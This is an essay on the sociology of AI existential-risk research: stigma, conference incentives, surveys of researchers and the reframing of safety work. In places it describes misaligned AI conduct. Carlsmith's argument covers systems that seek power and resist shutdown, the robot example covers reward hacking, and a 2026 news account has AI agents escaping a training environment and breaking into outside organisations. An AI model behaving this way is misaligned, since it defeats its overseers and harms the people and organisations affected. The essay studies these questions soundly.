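# Academic respectability and how machine learning researchers present existential risk from AI

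## What is at issue, and how does machine learning reward its researchers?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI causes humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future. "Extinction risk" refers only to the first of these. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Some machine learning researchers chose their topics because existential risk worried them, then described the work to colleagues in other terms. They called it robustness (a model's ability to keep working on unusual, shifted or deliberately misleading inputs) or trustworthy machine learning (an umbrella term for robustness, fairness, privacy, explanation and reliability), or they tied it to present harms (damage AI already does, such as discrimination and surveillance). The usual explanation is that talking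 about extinction damaged their standing among their peers. Whether that explanation holds, and whether anything besides the vocabulary changed, are questions for the sociology of science that can be studied without deciding whether the risk is real.

The terms AI safety and alignment cause confusion because people use them loosely. AI safety is research meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and researchers disagree about how much of it concerns extinction. Alignment is the attempt to get an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, though since about 2022 the word has also covered the routine training of chatbots. Research on present harms is usually called AI ethics, and mostly different people write it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found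 that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined researchers from the same camp. A safety researcher who starts to talk about present harms is therefore using the language of a community she probably does not work with.

### The argument that AI could cause extinction

The worry is older than modern machine learning. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, traces it from the fiction of Samuel Butler and Karel Čapek, through warnings by the computing pioneers Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, to I. J. Good's point in the 1960s that a machine able to improve itself might quickly escape control.

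Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, set out a modern version premise by premise in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). It will become possible and affordable to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering and persuasion, and that also make plans and understand their own situation. Companies and governments will have strong incentives to build and use them. Designers find it difficult to specify exactly what they want a system to do, so some of these systems will pursue goals that nobody intended. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and controls resources, so some of them will seek power over people. If enough of them succeed, humanity permanently loses its influence over the future. The further step to extinction rests on what *AI Research Considerations for Human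 Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls the Human Fragility Argument: most possible states of the Earth would kill us, so a system powerful enough to transform the planet, and not built with care for human survival, would probably bring about one of those states as a side effect. Even without a system that pursues unintended goals, people could use AI, through malice or accident, to create highly lethal pathogens, as *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes in its summary of the literature.

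### How researchers earn standing

Machine learning researchers earn credit mainly through conference papers rather than journal articles, the main unit of credit in most sciences. The three annual conferences that count most are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Authors submit a short paper (nine pages at NeurIPS, plus references and appendices), and several other researchers review and score it. The authors reply, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. Under the NeurIPS (2026) guidelines, reviewers judge quality, clarity, significance and originality. Quality mostly means whether the claims are well supported. Significance includes whether other people are likely to use the ideas or build on them,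 which reviewers can hardly judge without some view of what the field ought to care about.

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS each accept about a quarter of submissions. ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 valid submissions and 5,355 acceptances, a rate of 27.4%. ICML (2026) accepted 6,552 of 24,661, or about 26.6%. The main track of NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 in 2025, or 24.5%, which NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes as on par with previous years. The ICLR rate counts withdrawn papers as failures, so it understates the success rate of authors who don't withdraw. Authors withdrew 5,042 submissions, and the chairs accepted 39% of the 13,763 that reached a decision.

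When the odds of acceptance are this low, even a small penalty is worth avoiding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a paragraph about extinction lowers a paper's chance of acceptance from 25% to 20%. A doctoral student who makes eight submissions would then expect 1.6 acceptances instead of 2. She could never detect the difference in her own record, but she might well delete the paragraph anyway, because she would lose nothing that a committee counts.

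Abeba Birhane's thesis *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) describes acceptance at NeurIPS and ICML as a valuable commodity that institutions use to evaluate researchers, and observes that people write their papers to win over the reviewers. According to *Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning* (2020), a report on discussions at a NeurIPS workshop, the number of accepted papers determines whether professors get tenure (a permanent post), when students graduate, and what jobs those students can hope for. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) notes that companies have begun to use the same count in performance reviews. That paper revisits a 2014 experiment on how consistently NeurIPS reviewers judge, and warns that they are inconsistent enough to make the count a poor measure of a person, especially a young researcher with few papers to average over.

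The same is true of other sciences. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) collects similar evidence from across the sciences, where search committees look at how many papers a researcher has published and often at the h-index, the largest number h such that the researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Citations also attract more citations. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026), reviewing how scientists earn credit, describes what sociologists call the Matthew effect, in which recognition goes to work and people who already have it. Tenure and large grants then go to researchers who rank near the top.

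Reviewing is double-blind, so reviewers and authors do not see each other's names. Under the NeurIPS (2026) handbook, authors must leave out acknowledgements and cite their own earlier work as though someone else had written it. Authors may still post a named version of the paper online during review, and in the 2026 round of ICLR a malicious user exploited a flaw in the reviewing software and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large part of the submissions. Where anonymity holds, a reviewer cannot mark someone down for a reputation as a doomsayer, so any pressure at this stage bears on the text of the paper. Hiring committees, tenure committees and grant panels, by contrast, know whom they are judging and may know what that person has said in interviews.

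### Three things that "reframing" can mean

Reframing here means presenting research under a different motive or vocabulary from the one that led the researcher to it. In arguments about AI safety, people use the word more loosely to cover changes of wording, agenda and belief, which have quite different consequences.

Hanna, an invented researcher, privately thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. She studies whether models that behave well in testing also behave well in new situations, because she fears a very capable system that behaves well only while its makers are watching.

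Suppose Hanna replaces the description of that fear in her draft's introduction with the observation that medical image classifiers fail when a hospital buys a new scanner. She submits the paper with the same experiments and code, and her estimate is still 20%.

Now suppose that reviewers like the scanners, so she spends the next three years on them and drops the question of whether a model can tell a test from real use. Her research agenda has changed. Her private figure is still 20%, but the study she wanted to do has not been done, a loss that rewording alone would not have caused.

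Or her belief changes, and after some years she says 5% even to her closest friends, though her papers might look the same throughout. She may have met good counterarguments, or her confidence may have worn away because everyone she eats lunch with finds the idea silly.

Hanna says nothing false when she leaves out her motive, as authors often do. But if she told a panel audience that extinction from AI was science fiction while privately keeping her 20% estimate, she would be engaging in preference falsification, the social scientists' term for misstating one's private beliefs in public because of social pressure.

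Scientists under pressure can change how they describe their work without changing what they study, and the clearest numbers on this come from a different field. In 2003 members of the US Congress attacked a set of federally funded health studies, mostly on sexual behaviour and drug use. No one lost a grant. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, surveyed the scientists concerned and got answers from 82 of 162. Half of them (51%) said that they now removed "red flag" words from the titles and abstracts of their applications. One explained, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". About a quarter (24%) changed the research itself: 7% recast their studies, for instance by choosing less controversial groups of people to study, and 17% dropped topics or did not renew them. Rewording was therefore about twice as common as changing the research, though the two were sometimes hard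 to separate. Most of the scientists thought the new language cosmetic, but one said that the changes officials recommended could amount to doing a different project. The parallel with machine learning is loose, because the pressure on these scientists came from politicians, while machine learning researchers are supposed to have faced it from colleagues. Kempner also did not ask whether anyone's scientific opinions had shifted.

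### What evidence could separate them

A stranger who reads Hanna's paper on scanners cannot tell which of these things happened to her. Someone who cares about scanners and has never thought about extinction could have written the same paper. A large body of published work is ambiguous in the same way, so each kind of change needs its own kind of evidence.

The best evidence of changes in wording comes from pairs of texts, such as a draft and the final version, or a conference paper and a blog post in which the same author explains the same result to people who share her worries. If both texts describe the same method but only one mentions the motive, the difference is in the wording.

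Researchers' agendas, meaning which problems they work on, are hard to measure because most methods of sorting papers by topic rely on wording. Roytburg and Miller, for example, placed each paper on the safety side or the ethics side by counting matches with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They note that "interpretability" in safety and "transparency" in ethics both address the opacity of models. An author could therefore shift a paper's score by swapping one term for the other, without changing any experiment. A good study of agendas would classify papers by what the researchers did and follow the same people over time. It would also need a comparison group, because scientists increasingly switch topics during their careers for many reasons. If researchers who worry about extinction leave their topics no faster than others do, fear for their standing is a weak explanation of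 why they left.

Publications do not show what researchers believe, so confidential surveys and repeated interviews are the useful instruments here. Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024) provide a design worth copying in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*. They gave psychology professors ten controversial claims from their field and asked, on separate scales from 0 to 100, how confident they were that each claim was true or false and how reluctant they would be to share that belief in a professional setting. Professors who were more confident that a taboo claim was true also reported more self-censorship, so anyone who judged opinion by what people said at conferences would have underestimated support for those claims. Asking machine learning researchers the same two questions about a statement on AI and extinction would separate what they think from what they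 will say.

A survey like this has weaknesses. About one in ten of the 4,603 professors whom Clark and colleagues invited answered any of it, and people who censor themselves may be the ones who ignore such invitations. Two surveys taken years apart can also differ through a selection effect, because newcomers who think differently have joined the field, even if nobody has changed their mind. Researchers can detect a change in belief only by asking the same people again, and even then small changes mean little. Carlsmith put the chance of existential catastrophe by the route he described at about 5% by 2070 and called his figure "highly-unstable". If Hanna says 20% one year and 15% the next, the difference may only reflect her mood.

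### Stigma and ordinary disagreement

Stigma here means losing standing for raising a subject, however good the argument. Ordinary disagreement can also explain a poor reception. Many researchers have considered the case for extinction risk and find it weak. A reviewer who rejects one of Carlsmith's premises is entitled to say so, and to mark down a paper whose importance depends on that premise. The author may feel shunned even though the reviewer was just not persuaded.

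When Clark and colleagues asked how peers should treat scholars who put forward taboo conclusions, they listed "normal scientific criticism", such as commentaries on perceived errors, separately from refusing to publish work regardless of its merits, refusing to hire or promote people who meet the usual standards, and stigmatizing the scholars' students and co-authors. The distinction is useful because scholars can answer criticism of errors with a better argument, but a better argument does not remove the penalties, some of which fall on people who never made the argument.

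A good test for stigma would hold the quality of the work fixed and vary only the subject. One could give reviewers the same technical paper with one of two introductions, about extinction or about hospital scanners, assigned at random. If the extinction version got lower marks for technical soundness, that would be good evidence of stigma, because the proofs and experiments are the same. Lower marks for significance alone would be harder to interpret, since a reviewer may sincerely think the motive is far-fetched. It would help to add a third introduction with a motive that is equally speculative but carries no stigma, such as that the method might one day help to control fusion reactors. If reviewers marked down the fusion version as much as the extinction version, they would be showing a general distaste for speculation.

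Medical researchers have tried something similar. Times Higher Education described how Edzard Ernst, Karl Resch and John Garrow wrote two versions of a short, methodologically sound but fictitious report of a drug-style trial to test covertly whether reviewers were biased against an unconventional therapy. According to the newspaper, the result seemed at first reading to support the complaint of bias.

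Repeating the trick at a real computer science conference would be difficult. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* explains that venues typically forbid authors to submit the same paper to two places at once, and that the decisions matter too much to people's careers for anyone to tamper with them freely. Randomized experiments on peer review are still possible, and NeurIPS's chairs run them on their own process with approval from an ethics board. But an experimenter would need roughly 1,100 papers with each introduction to have an 80% chance of detecting the hypothetical penalty from earlier, a fall in acceptance from 25% to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level. NeurIPS receives far more papers than that, but in most of them an opening paragraph about human extinction would look absurd even if the topic carried no stigma. Without such a trial, much of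 the evidence has to come from researchers' own accounts of how their colleagues treated them.

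## Was there a stigma against talk of AI catastrophe, and how much is left?

### What researchers remember

David Krueger, now a machine learning professor, gives the fullest account of the stigma. He joined the field soon after 2012, when deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) had started to beat other methods. In 2026 he recalled that colleagues in those early years openly mocked him for thinking that AI might wipe out humanity. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines far more capable than people might escape human control. AI researchers often dismissed it as "philosophy", and Krueger complains that they used the word as if it settled the matter.

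Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the main AI textbook, raised the danger of AI catastrophe at a conference panel in 2013, and in April 2014 he published an article about it with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark. Krueger hoped this would end the claim that no serious person was worried. But people around Krueger wrote Russell off as a "GOFAI" researcher, short for "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that machine learning had displaced. Meanwhile, the three best-known leaders of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, all played the risk down. Krueger suspects they didn't want to hear bad news about a technique that was finally working after years out of favor.

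Andrew Ng, another prominent deep learning researcher, said that worrying about such things was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People remember the remark as ridicule, and it was, but Ng was also arguing that dangerous AI, like crowding on a planet where nobody lives, was a problem for some distant generation. Someone could accept that very advanced AI would be dangerous and still agree with him about when to start working on the problem.

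Krueger says the tone changed in about 2016, when the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a first workshop at a major machine learning conference gave the subject some legitimacy. When strangers at conferences asked what he worked on, he would say he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone. They would call that cool and mention their own work on computer vision or graph neural networks. If he asked whether they worried about it too, they mostly said they thought about their own research area. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult, whose beliefs it is kinder not to bring up. Bengio's position softened in the same period, from roughly "this is nonsense" to roughly "a few people should think about it, but we have more pressing problems". Krueger adds that some hostility remains.

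Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, who share Krueger's worry, described the stigma more harshly in 2022, writing that safety and value alignment were "generally toxic words" in machine learning. They said "safety" was recovering because people had come to associate it with two respected topics, robustness and reliability, but that researchers who discussed superintelligence still heard that they were "not serious" or were talking "science fiction".

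Krueger's account that open mockery faded after 2016 doesn't necessarily conflict with the description "toxic" in 2022. Krueger mostly reports what people said to his face, while Hendrycks and Woodside were describing how the field reacted to certain words. A researcher can be friendly in conversation and still react badly to the word "superintelligence" in a paper.

### Why the subject had a bad name

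Krueger had expected to find good reasons for the lack of concern. In *Facing AI Extinction* (2023), a New Scientist article, he wrote that after ten years in the field he believed the main reasons were "cultural and historical".

AI researchers made promises they could not keep, and funding and interest collapsed in the 1970s and again around 1990, in slumps called AI winters. Many researchers then avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because it made them sound like dreamers or salesmen. They said they worked on machine learning, pattern recognition, knowledge-based systems or informatics. Computer scientists were therefore rewording their work for the sake of respectability decades before anyone did so over the risk of extinction.

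According to Krueger, the failed hype cycles also made researchers less ambitious. By 2012 most had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and had turned to particular tasks such as autonomous driving. To people with that training, someone who warned about machines outthinking humanity must have sounded like the boosters who had embarrassed the field before. This explanation is plausible, but it fits older researchers better than younger ones, because anyone who started a doctorate after 2012 had never worked through an AI winter and would have had to pick up the caution from supervisors.

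Calling an argument "philosophy" or "science fiction" places it outside the field. Sociologists call this boundary work, a term Thomas Gieryn introduced in 1983 for the ways scientists distinguish science from other activities, often to protect their authority and funding. Boundary work can be reasonable, as when astronomers dismiss astrology without rebutting each horoscope. But it is a poor reply to an argument that has premises, because it doesn't identify a false premise. If a critic tells Joe Carlsmith that training will not produce systems with unintended goals, he can respond to that claim, but calling his argument science fiction gives him no specific claim to answer.

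In Russell's case, the boundary ran inside computer science, between an older school and a newer one. The complaint about GOFAI is a real objection if it means that a trained network need not have a goal in the sense that a classical planning program has one, and that Russell was reasoning from the kind of machine he knew. Without that argument, the complaint seems unfair, because Russell's best-known line, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", makes the same point as Carlsmith's premise about systems that keep running, and the point doesn't depend on how anyone builds the system. It's unclear from Krueger's account how many of his colleagues had that argument in mind.

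Researchers also had very little to experiment on. Krueger notes that no safe experiment can settle whether an AI system will kill everyone, and that people often dismiss the concern for this reason. A subject with no experiments starts at a disadvantage even with open-minded conference reviewers. If the lack of test systems was the main problem, attitudes should have softened as soon as researchers had models that misbehaved in interesting ways. They did soften, but the same would have happened if people had simply been waiting for evidence.

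### Interviews and a survey from 2022

Two studies from the first half of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, asked researchers directly. In February and March, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 machine learning researchers over Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates found 92 of them through papers submitted to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and five through recommendations. Most were fairly junior, with 38 doctoral students and a median age of about 30. Eighty-seven were men, and 57 worked in the United States.

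*Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* contains eleven conversations that Gates released. The researchers were paid to take part and agreed to let Gates share the transcripts without their names. Because they were not named, they had less to fear from speaking freely than they would have had on a conference panel. The invitation did not mention AI safety. Gates has said that the response rate was generally very low and that this tilted the sample towards friendly people, among other groups.

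Gates began by asking interviewees what excited and worried them about AI, then turned to three main topics. The first was when, if ever, there would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Gates described as AI with the cognitive capacities to be, say, a chief executive. The second was whether highly intelligent systems would fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and whether that would be dangerous. The third was whether such systems would have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. Gates often argued back, so the interviews were more like debates than questionnaires.

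Three quarters of the interviewees said at some point that AGI would arrive eventually. Of these, 32% gave a date within 50 years, 40% said 50 to 200 years and 18% said more than 200, with some giving more than one answer. Gates found that most had never thought about AI 50 years ahead, and several said how hard the question was. Many were frustrated with the public's picture of AI and said, in effect, that this was "not a Terminator situation".

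Of the 95 people who responded to the argument that systems will fail to do what their designers intended, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid at some point. At least 18 therefore said both within an hour. Those who objected said that developers would test systems before releasing them, that normal progress would solve the problem, or that humans are not perfectly aligned with one another either. Fewer people accepted the argument about systems resisting shutdown. Its critics said that reward functions don't work this way, or that people could physically stop the machine.

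These objections dispute the argument's premises, and the people who made them had evidently listened to it. Many interviewees, though, were unfamiliar with the subject. About three quarters had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Of the 55 who at some point found the argument about designers' intentions valid, 30 had never heard of alignment before. Some of the indifference that Krueger met at conferences may therefore have come from unfamiliarity rather than stigma. When Gates followed up five to six months later, 51% said that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said that it had led them to do something new at work.

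Gates also asked some interviewees whether they would consider working on alignment, and 13 of the 55 who answered were potentially interested. The others mostly said that it was not their problem, that they had other interests and skills, or that they would want to see examples in current systems first. Gates was less likely to ask people who had already rejected the arguments, so 13 out of 55 probably overstates the interest. The other numbers are also rough, because Gates did not ask everyone every question, and one helper, who knew what the study was about, sorted most of the answers into categories.

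The second study, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. It counted only people with at least two recent papers at the field's main conferences. The 327 respondents were about 5% of those eligible, with researchers from the United States overrepresented and those from Asia underrepresented.

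Respondents said whether they agreed with each of a list of statements and then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree. The guesses make the survey useful for studying stigma, because when people hide a view, their colleagues tend to underestimate how common it is, and each person who holds it feels more alone than they are. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The average guess was 37%, according to the conference version of the same paper (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023). For the statement that AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, 58% agreed and the average guess was 56%.

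Respondents could be badly wrong about their colleagues on other matters. They thought that 47% believed larger versions of existing methods would solve practically any important problem in NLP, when only 17% did. Their close estimate on catastrophe is therefore some evidence against the idea that concerned researchers formed a large silent group whose size nobody suspected, at least in NLP in mid-2022. The evidence is limited because respondents guessed in bands 20 points wide, and an average can be right while many of the individual guesses are wrong.

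Michael and colleagues warn that a young researcher might avoid an important topic because she wrongly thinks her colleagues don't value it. If the topic is catastrophe, she might be right about them. If a conference picked three reviewers at random from the people who took a side on that statement, there would be about a 70% chance that at least two thought such a catastrophe implausible. She therefore has good reason to leave it out of her introduction, even if none of those reviewers would think less of her for believing it.

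It is less clear what the 36% believed. Some respondents complained that "all-out nuclear war" set the bar too high and said they would have agreed with a weaker statement. Others objected to the idea that AI makes "decisions", since people choose the data and where to use the system. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a summary posted by a member of the survey team, includes respondents' comments describing scenarios such as a system that fails in an unfamiliar situation and launches weapons. One reader replied that "plausible" might mean a 1% chance to one person and "not completely impossible" to another. Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) agreed more often than respondents as a whole, and Michael and colleagues suggest that they may have been thinking of the harm that existing technology already does to such groups. A nuclear-scale catastrophe would also be much less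 severe than extinction.

Many respondents to the same survey still expected another collapse. Thirty percent expected funding and jobs in NLP to fall by at least half within ten years, and 62% expected this within thirty. This somewhat supports Krueger's point about hype cycles, though people can expect a slump without being afraid to talk about powerful AI.

### How far to trust the testimony

Neither study measured stigma directly. They didn't ask respondents what they would think of a colleague who raised the subject, or how reluctant they would be to raise it themselves. Clark and colleagues had asked psychologists such questions about their own taboos. The testimony is still the main evidence of stigma, and it has problems.

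One reader asked Hendrycks and Woodside how "toxic" could be right when researchers in a 2016 survey by the group AI Impacts had given fairly mild answers about Russell's argument. The reply was that the sentence rested mainly on Hendrycks's years of experience in the field, and that surveys do not always capture how people feel about a research area or the people in it. Someone can also agree that an argument points at an important problem without wanting anyone to work on it now. In the same survey, more than 60% had treated the problem as a low present concern. This is a fair answer to the survey evidence, but it does not show that researchers saw the topic as toxic, since most machine learning researchers would give a low priority to most of one another's topics.

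The strong word therefore rests largely on one man's impressions. Hendrycks was well placed to form them, but he also had a strong interest in how the field treated his subject. The same is true of Krueger, whose account goes back to 2013 and earlier. He reports behaviour, such as the open mockery and the dismissal of Russell, but also his own interpretation of what people thought. The stranger who said "that's cool" and went back to graph neural networks may have thought him a crank, or may have had just as little interest in anyone else's topic. Krueger himself says that after 2016 people gave his topic a similar kind of respect to other topics, so this later period is weak evidence of stigma. Both men have had successful research careers, so any stigma did not shut them out, but anyone it did shut out is less likely to be writing about life in machine learning.

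Sceptics can explain this history without any stigma. In 2014 the best AI systems could label photographs and play simple video games. Nobody had built anything that could make long-range plans, let alone resist shutdown, and a researcher who thought human-level AI was a century off had little reason to study how it might go wrong. Gates, who wants more people to work on the problem, has some sympathy with this view. He thinks someone who worried about alignment in the 1950s could hardly have made progress without knowing about deep learning. On this account, concerned researchers presented a weak case, kept hearing the same obvious objections, and mistook the repetition for hostility. Their colleagues took more interest once the evidence improved, as scientists should.

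This explains Gates's interviews well and much of Ng's position, though not his choice of comparison. It does not explain why people called Bostrom's book "philosophy" without saying more, or why they answered Russell by naming the school he belonged to. Krueger also says that in his experience AI researchers often didn't know the arguments they rejected, and Gates's figures on who had heard of alignment give that some support. Most likely, some people sneered, particularly before 2016, while a larger number either had an objection or had never thought much about the matter, though nobody recorded the proportions at the time.

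By 2025, most experts in at least one survey accepted catastrophic risk from AI as a proper subject for their colleagues. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. AI safety researchers agreed most strongly, averaging 4.7 on a five-point scale, but the other two groups, academics and engineers, also averaged well above the midpoint, at about 3.7 and 3.9. Yet 42% of all respondents agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. At least 19% must therefore have agreed with both statements, doubting one version of the danger without ruling out the subject. They presumably had other catastrophes in mind, or thought that somebody should worry about AGI even if they did not.

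People who care about the subject may be more willing to answer such surveys. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, says she ignored an invitation to another survey of AI researchers. She speculates that those who respond are more often junior or "keen to have their voices heard". If she is right, surveys will find more concern than the field's leaders express. But junior researchers have the most to lose by speaking openly, so an anonymous survey may be one of the few places where they say what they think.

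### The position in late 2026

On 16 September 2026, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, the United Kingdom's science academy, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, asking the society to declare the pace of AI development an "emergency" (*Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'*, Times Higher Education, 2026). Almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day. Luckhurst (2026) reported in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* that another 500 mathematicians later endorsed the letter. She also reported that the society hosted a conference on 29 October, where about 300 people filled the room and 700 more joined online, but she doubted that a conference was what the signatories had in mind.

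Eminent scientists had issued public warnings before. Hawking, a fellow of the Royal Society, did so in 2014, and Krueger remembers how little it changed. The 2026 warning was new in the number of people behind it and the experience they drew on. The signatories wrote that in three months they had watched the leading models go from about the level of a strong student to solving open questions at the forefront of research. That experience makes them good witnesses to how fast AI is improving at mathematics, but it gives them no special knowledge of whether a very capable system would turn against people, which is the step sceptics had always doubted.

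The letter is also weak evidence about machine learning. The signatories are mathematicians with some of the most secure reputations in science, but those reputations do not determine how papers are reviewed at NeurIPS. A doctoral student in computer vision learns from the letter that she can mention the subject to a mathematician, but she learns less about what her own thesis committee would think.

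In the *Q&A* that UW News (2026) published the same day, five AI researchers at the University of Washington discussed recent break-ins by AI systems. That summer, OpenAI had announced that swarms of its AI agents had escaped a training environment and hacked into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had then disclosed that its own agents had broken into outside organizations. According to the article's introduction, many AI experts regard "Terminator-esque claims" about AI killing everyone as distractions from the real risks of current systems.

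The researchers themselves were more measured. Franziska Roesner, a computer security specialist, found the break-ins somewhat alarming because companies were running complicated systems without standard safeguards, not because of "hypothetical risks from an anthropomorphized runaway AI". Noah Smith, a computer scientist, said the public knew too little about "the cage the beast was in", and that the incidents might show that the models had an important new ability without showing the broader danger people inferred. Aylin Caliskan thought anyone who connects such complex systems to one another should expect unforeseen exploits by default.

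Roesner's phrase "anthropomorphized runaway AI" slightly recalls the old charge of "science fiction". Otherwise the three disputed an inference and gave their reasons, as Gates's interviewees had in 2022. They also had incidents to argue about, which nobody had in 2014.

Their colleagues raised a different suspicion, about the companies' motives. Ryan Calo, a law professor, wondered whether OpenAI was trying to show that its systems were just as scary as Anthropic's, though he too found the behaviour concerning. Chirag Shah, an information scientist, half-agreed with critics who say that the big laboratories are creating a scare to distract people from the harm that AI already does. He saw no contradiction in also agreeing with Hinton, who once played down the risk and now warns of security threats from the most advanced models. Krueger regards "AI is all hype" as the modern version of the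 old claim that real AI was too far off to worry about. He thinks the hype claim is plainly false, because people were working on AI safety before OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind existed. That history shows that the companies did not invent the worry, though they may still exaggerate it.

The mathematicians expected this suspicion. Their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* states near the start that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies. Ben Green, the Oxford mathematician who announced the letter on Terence Tao's blog, wrote in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) that people often ask whether such warnings are just hype from the companies, and that mathematicians could see the speed of progress independently. Tao, one of the best-known mathematicians alive, supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked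 with the AI industry. Many machine learning researchers could not claim the same independence, since the companies under suspicion employ them, fund their work or may one day hire them.

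## How was research on extinction risk reworded for machine learning?

### The 2015 open letter

In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. By Krueger's account, all three were playing down the danger of advanced AI in those years. Nick Bostrom also signed, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had warned about superintelligent machines for years. People with such different views could all sign the letter because its demands were so modest. Its text does not contain the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". The signatories called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and to avoid "potential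 pitfalls", which they did not name.

The letter's organiser, the Future of Life Institute, was more specifically worried about existential risk. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, reported at the time that the institute works "to mitigate existential risks to humanity". The letter followed a private conference that the institute held in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015. According to *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015), the institute shared the cost with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had also co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. The list of prominent signatories opens with AI professors and the founders of AI companies, with Bostrom forty-fifth and Yudkowsky forty-eighth.

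The research agenda attached to the letter included the worry, but not on its first pages. The published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), begins with unemployment, liability for self-driving cars and software bugs. Under long-term priorities, it discusses systems that stop people from switching them off, gather resources or take control of their own reward signals. Its bluntest phrase, about powerful systems that would "threaten humanity", comes from a quotation from a Stanford study programme. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark also noted that people had called the agenda "anti-AI", and they rejected the charge. So they knew that part of their audience was hostile, although the charge was that they opposed AI rather than that they were cranks.

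The press saw the concern behind the letter's mild wording. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* said the letter addressed concerns about AI "developing beyond human control", which the signatories had not written. But the wording let people sign without taking a position on extinction. LeCun could sign it sincerely, since hardly anyone opposes AI that does what we want.

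### An office robot in place of a superintelligence

The following year, six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Krueger credits with giving the subject some legitimacy. One of them, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. Two others, Jacob Steinhardt and Paul Christiano, had signed the 2015 letter as graduate students, and a Future of Life Institute grant supported Christiano's work.

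"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) addressed machine learning researchers and offered them problems "ready for experimentation today". Its key word was "accident", meaning that a designer had a task in mind but the system built for it did something harmful and unexpected. That definition covers harms ranging from a broken vase to human extinction.

Amodei and colleagues explained in their introduction why they were leaving out superintelligent agents with badly specified objectives. Public discussion had dwelt on such agents, they wrote, but "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and they thought that doing so could lead to needless speculation without precision. They did not call the scenarios impossible, and in their conclusion they wrote that the risk of larger accidents was harder to gauge but worth preparing for. Near the end they put MIRI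 and Bostrom's institute at Oxford under the heading "Futurist Community", described MIRI's work as more philosophical, and contrasted it with their own practical experiments. This is boundary work of the kind Gieryn described, though they had ties to the community they were setting apart. Their acknowledgements thank Krueger, and also Daniel Dewey, who had co-written the agenda attached to the 2015 letter.

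To illustrate their five problems they imagined a robot that cleans an office.

The first problem is negative side effects. A robot earns a reward for moving a box across a room, and the quickest route goes through a vase. Its designer could subtract points for broken vases, but an office is full of other things the robot could damage, such as walls and electrical sockets. She could penalise any change to the room, but then the robot would also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. It would be better to penalise only differences from how the room would look if the robot had stood still, but a robot halfway through lifting a heavy box can't safely stop.

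Another problem is reward hacking, where the robot scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. If the designer rewards it for seeing no mess, it can disable its own vision or cover the mess. If she rewards it for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. And if she rewards it for using bleach because good cleaning uses a lot of bleach, the robot can pour the bottle down the drain.

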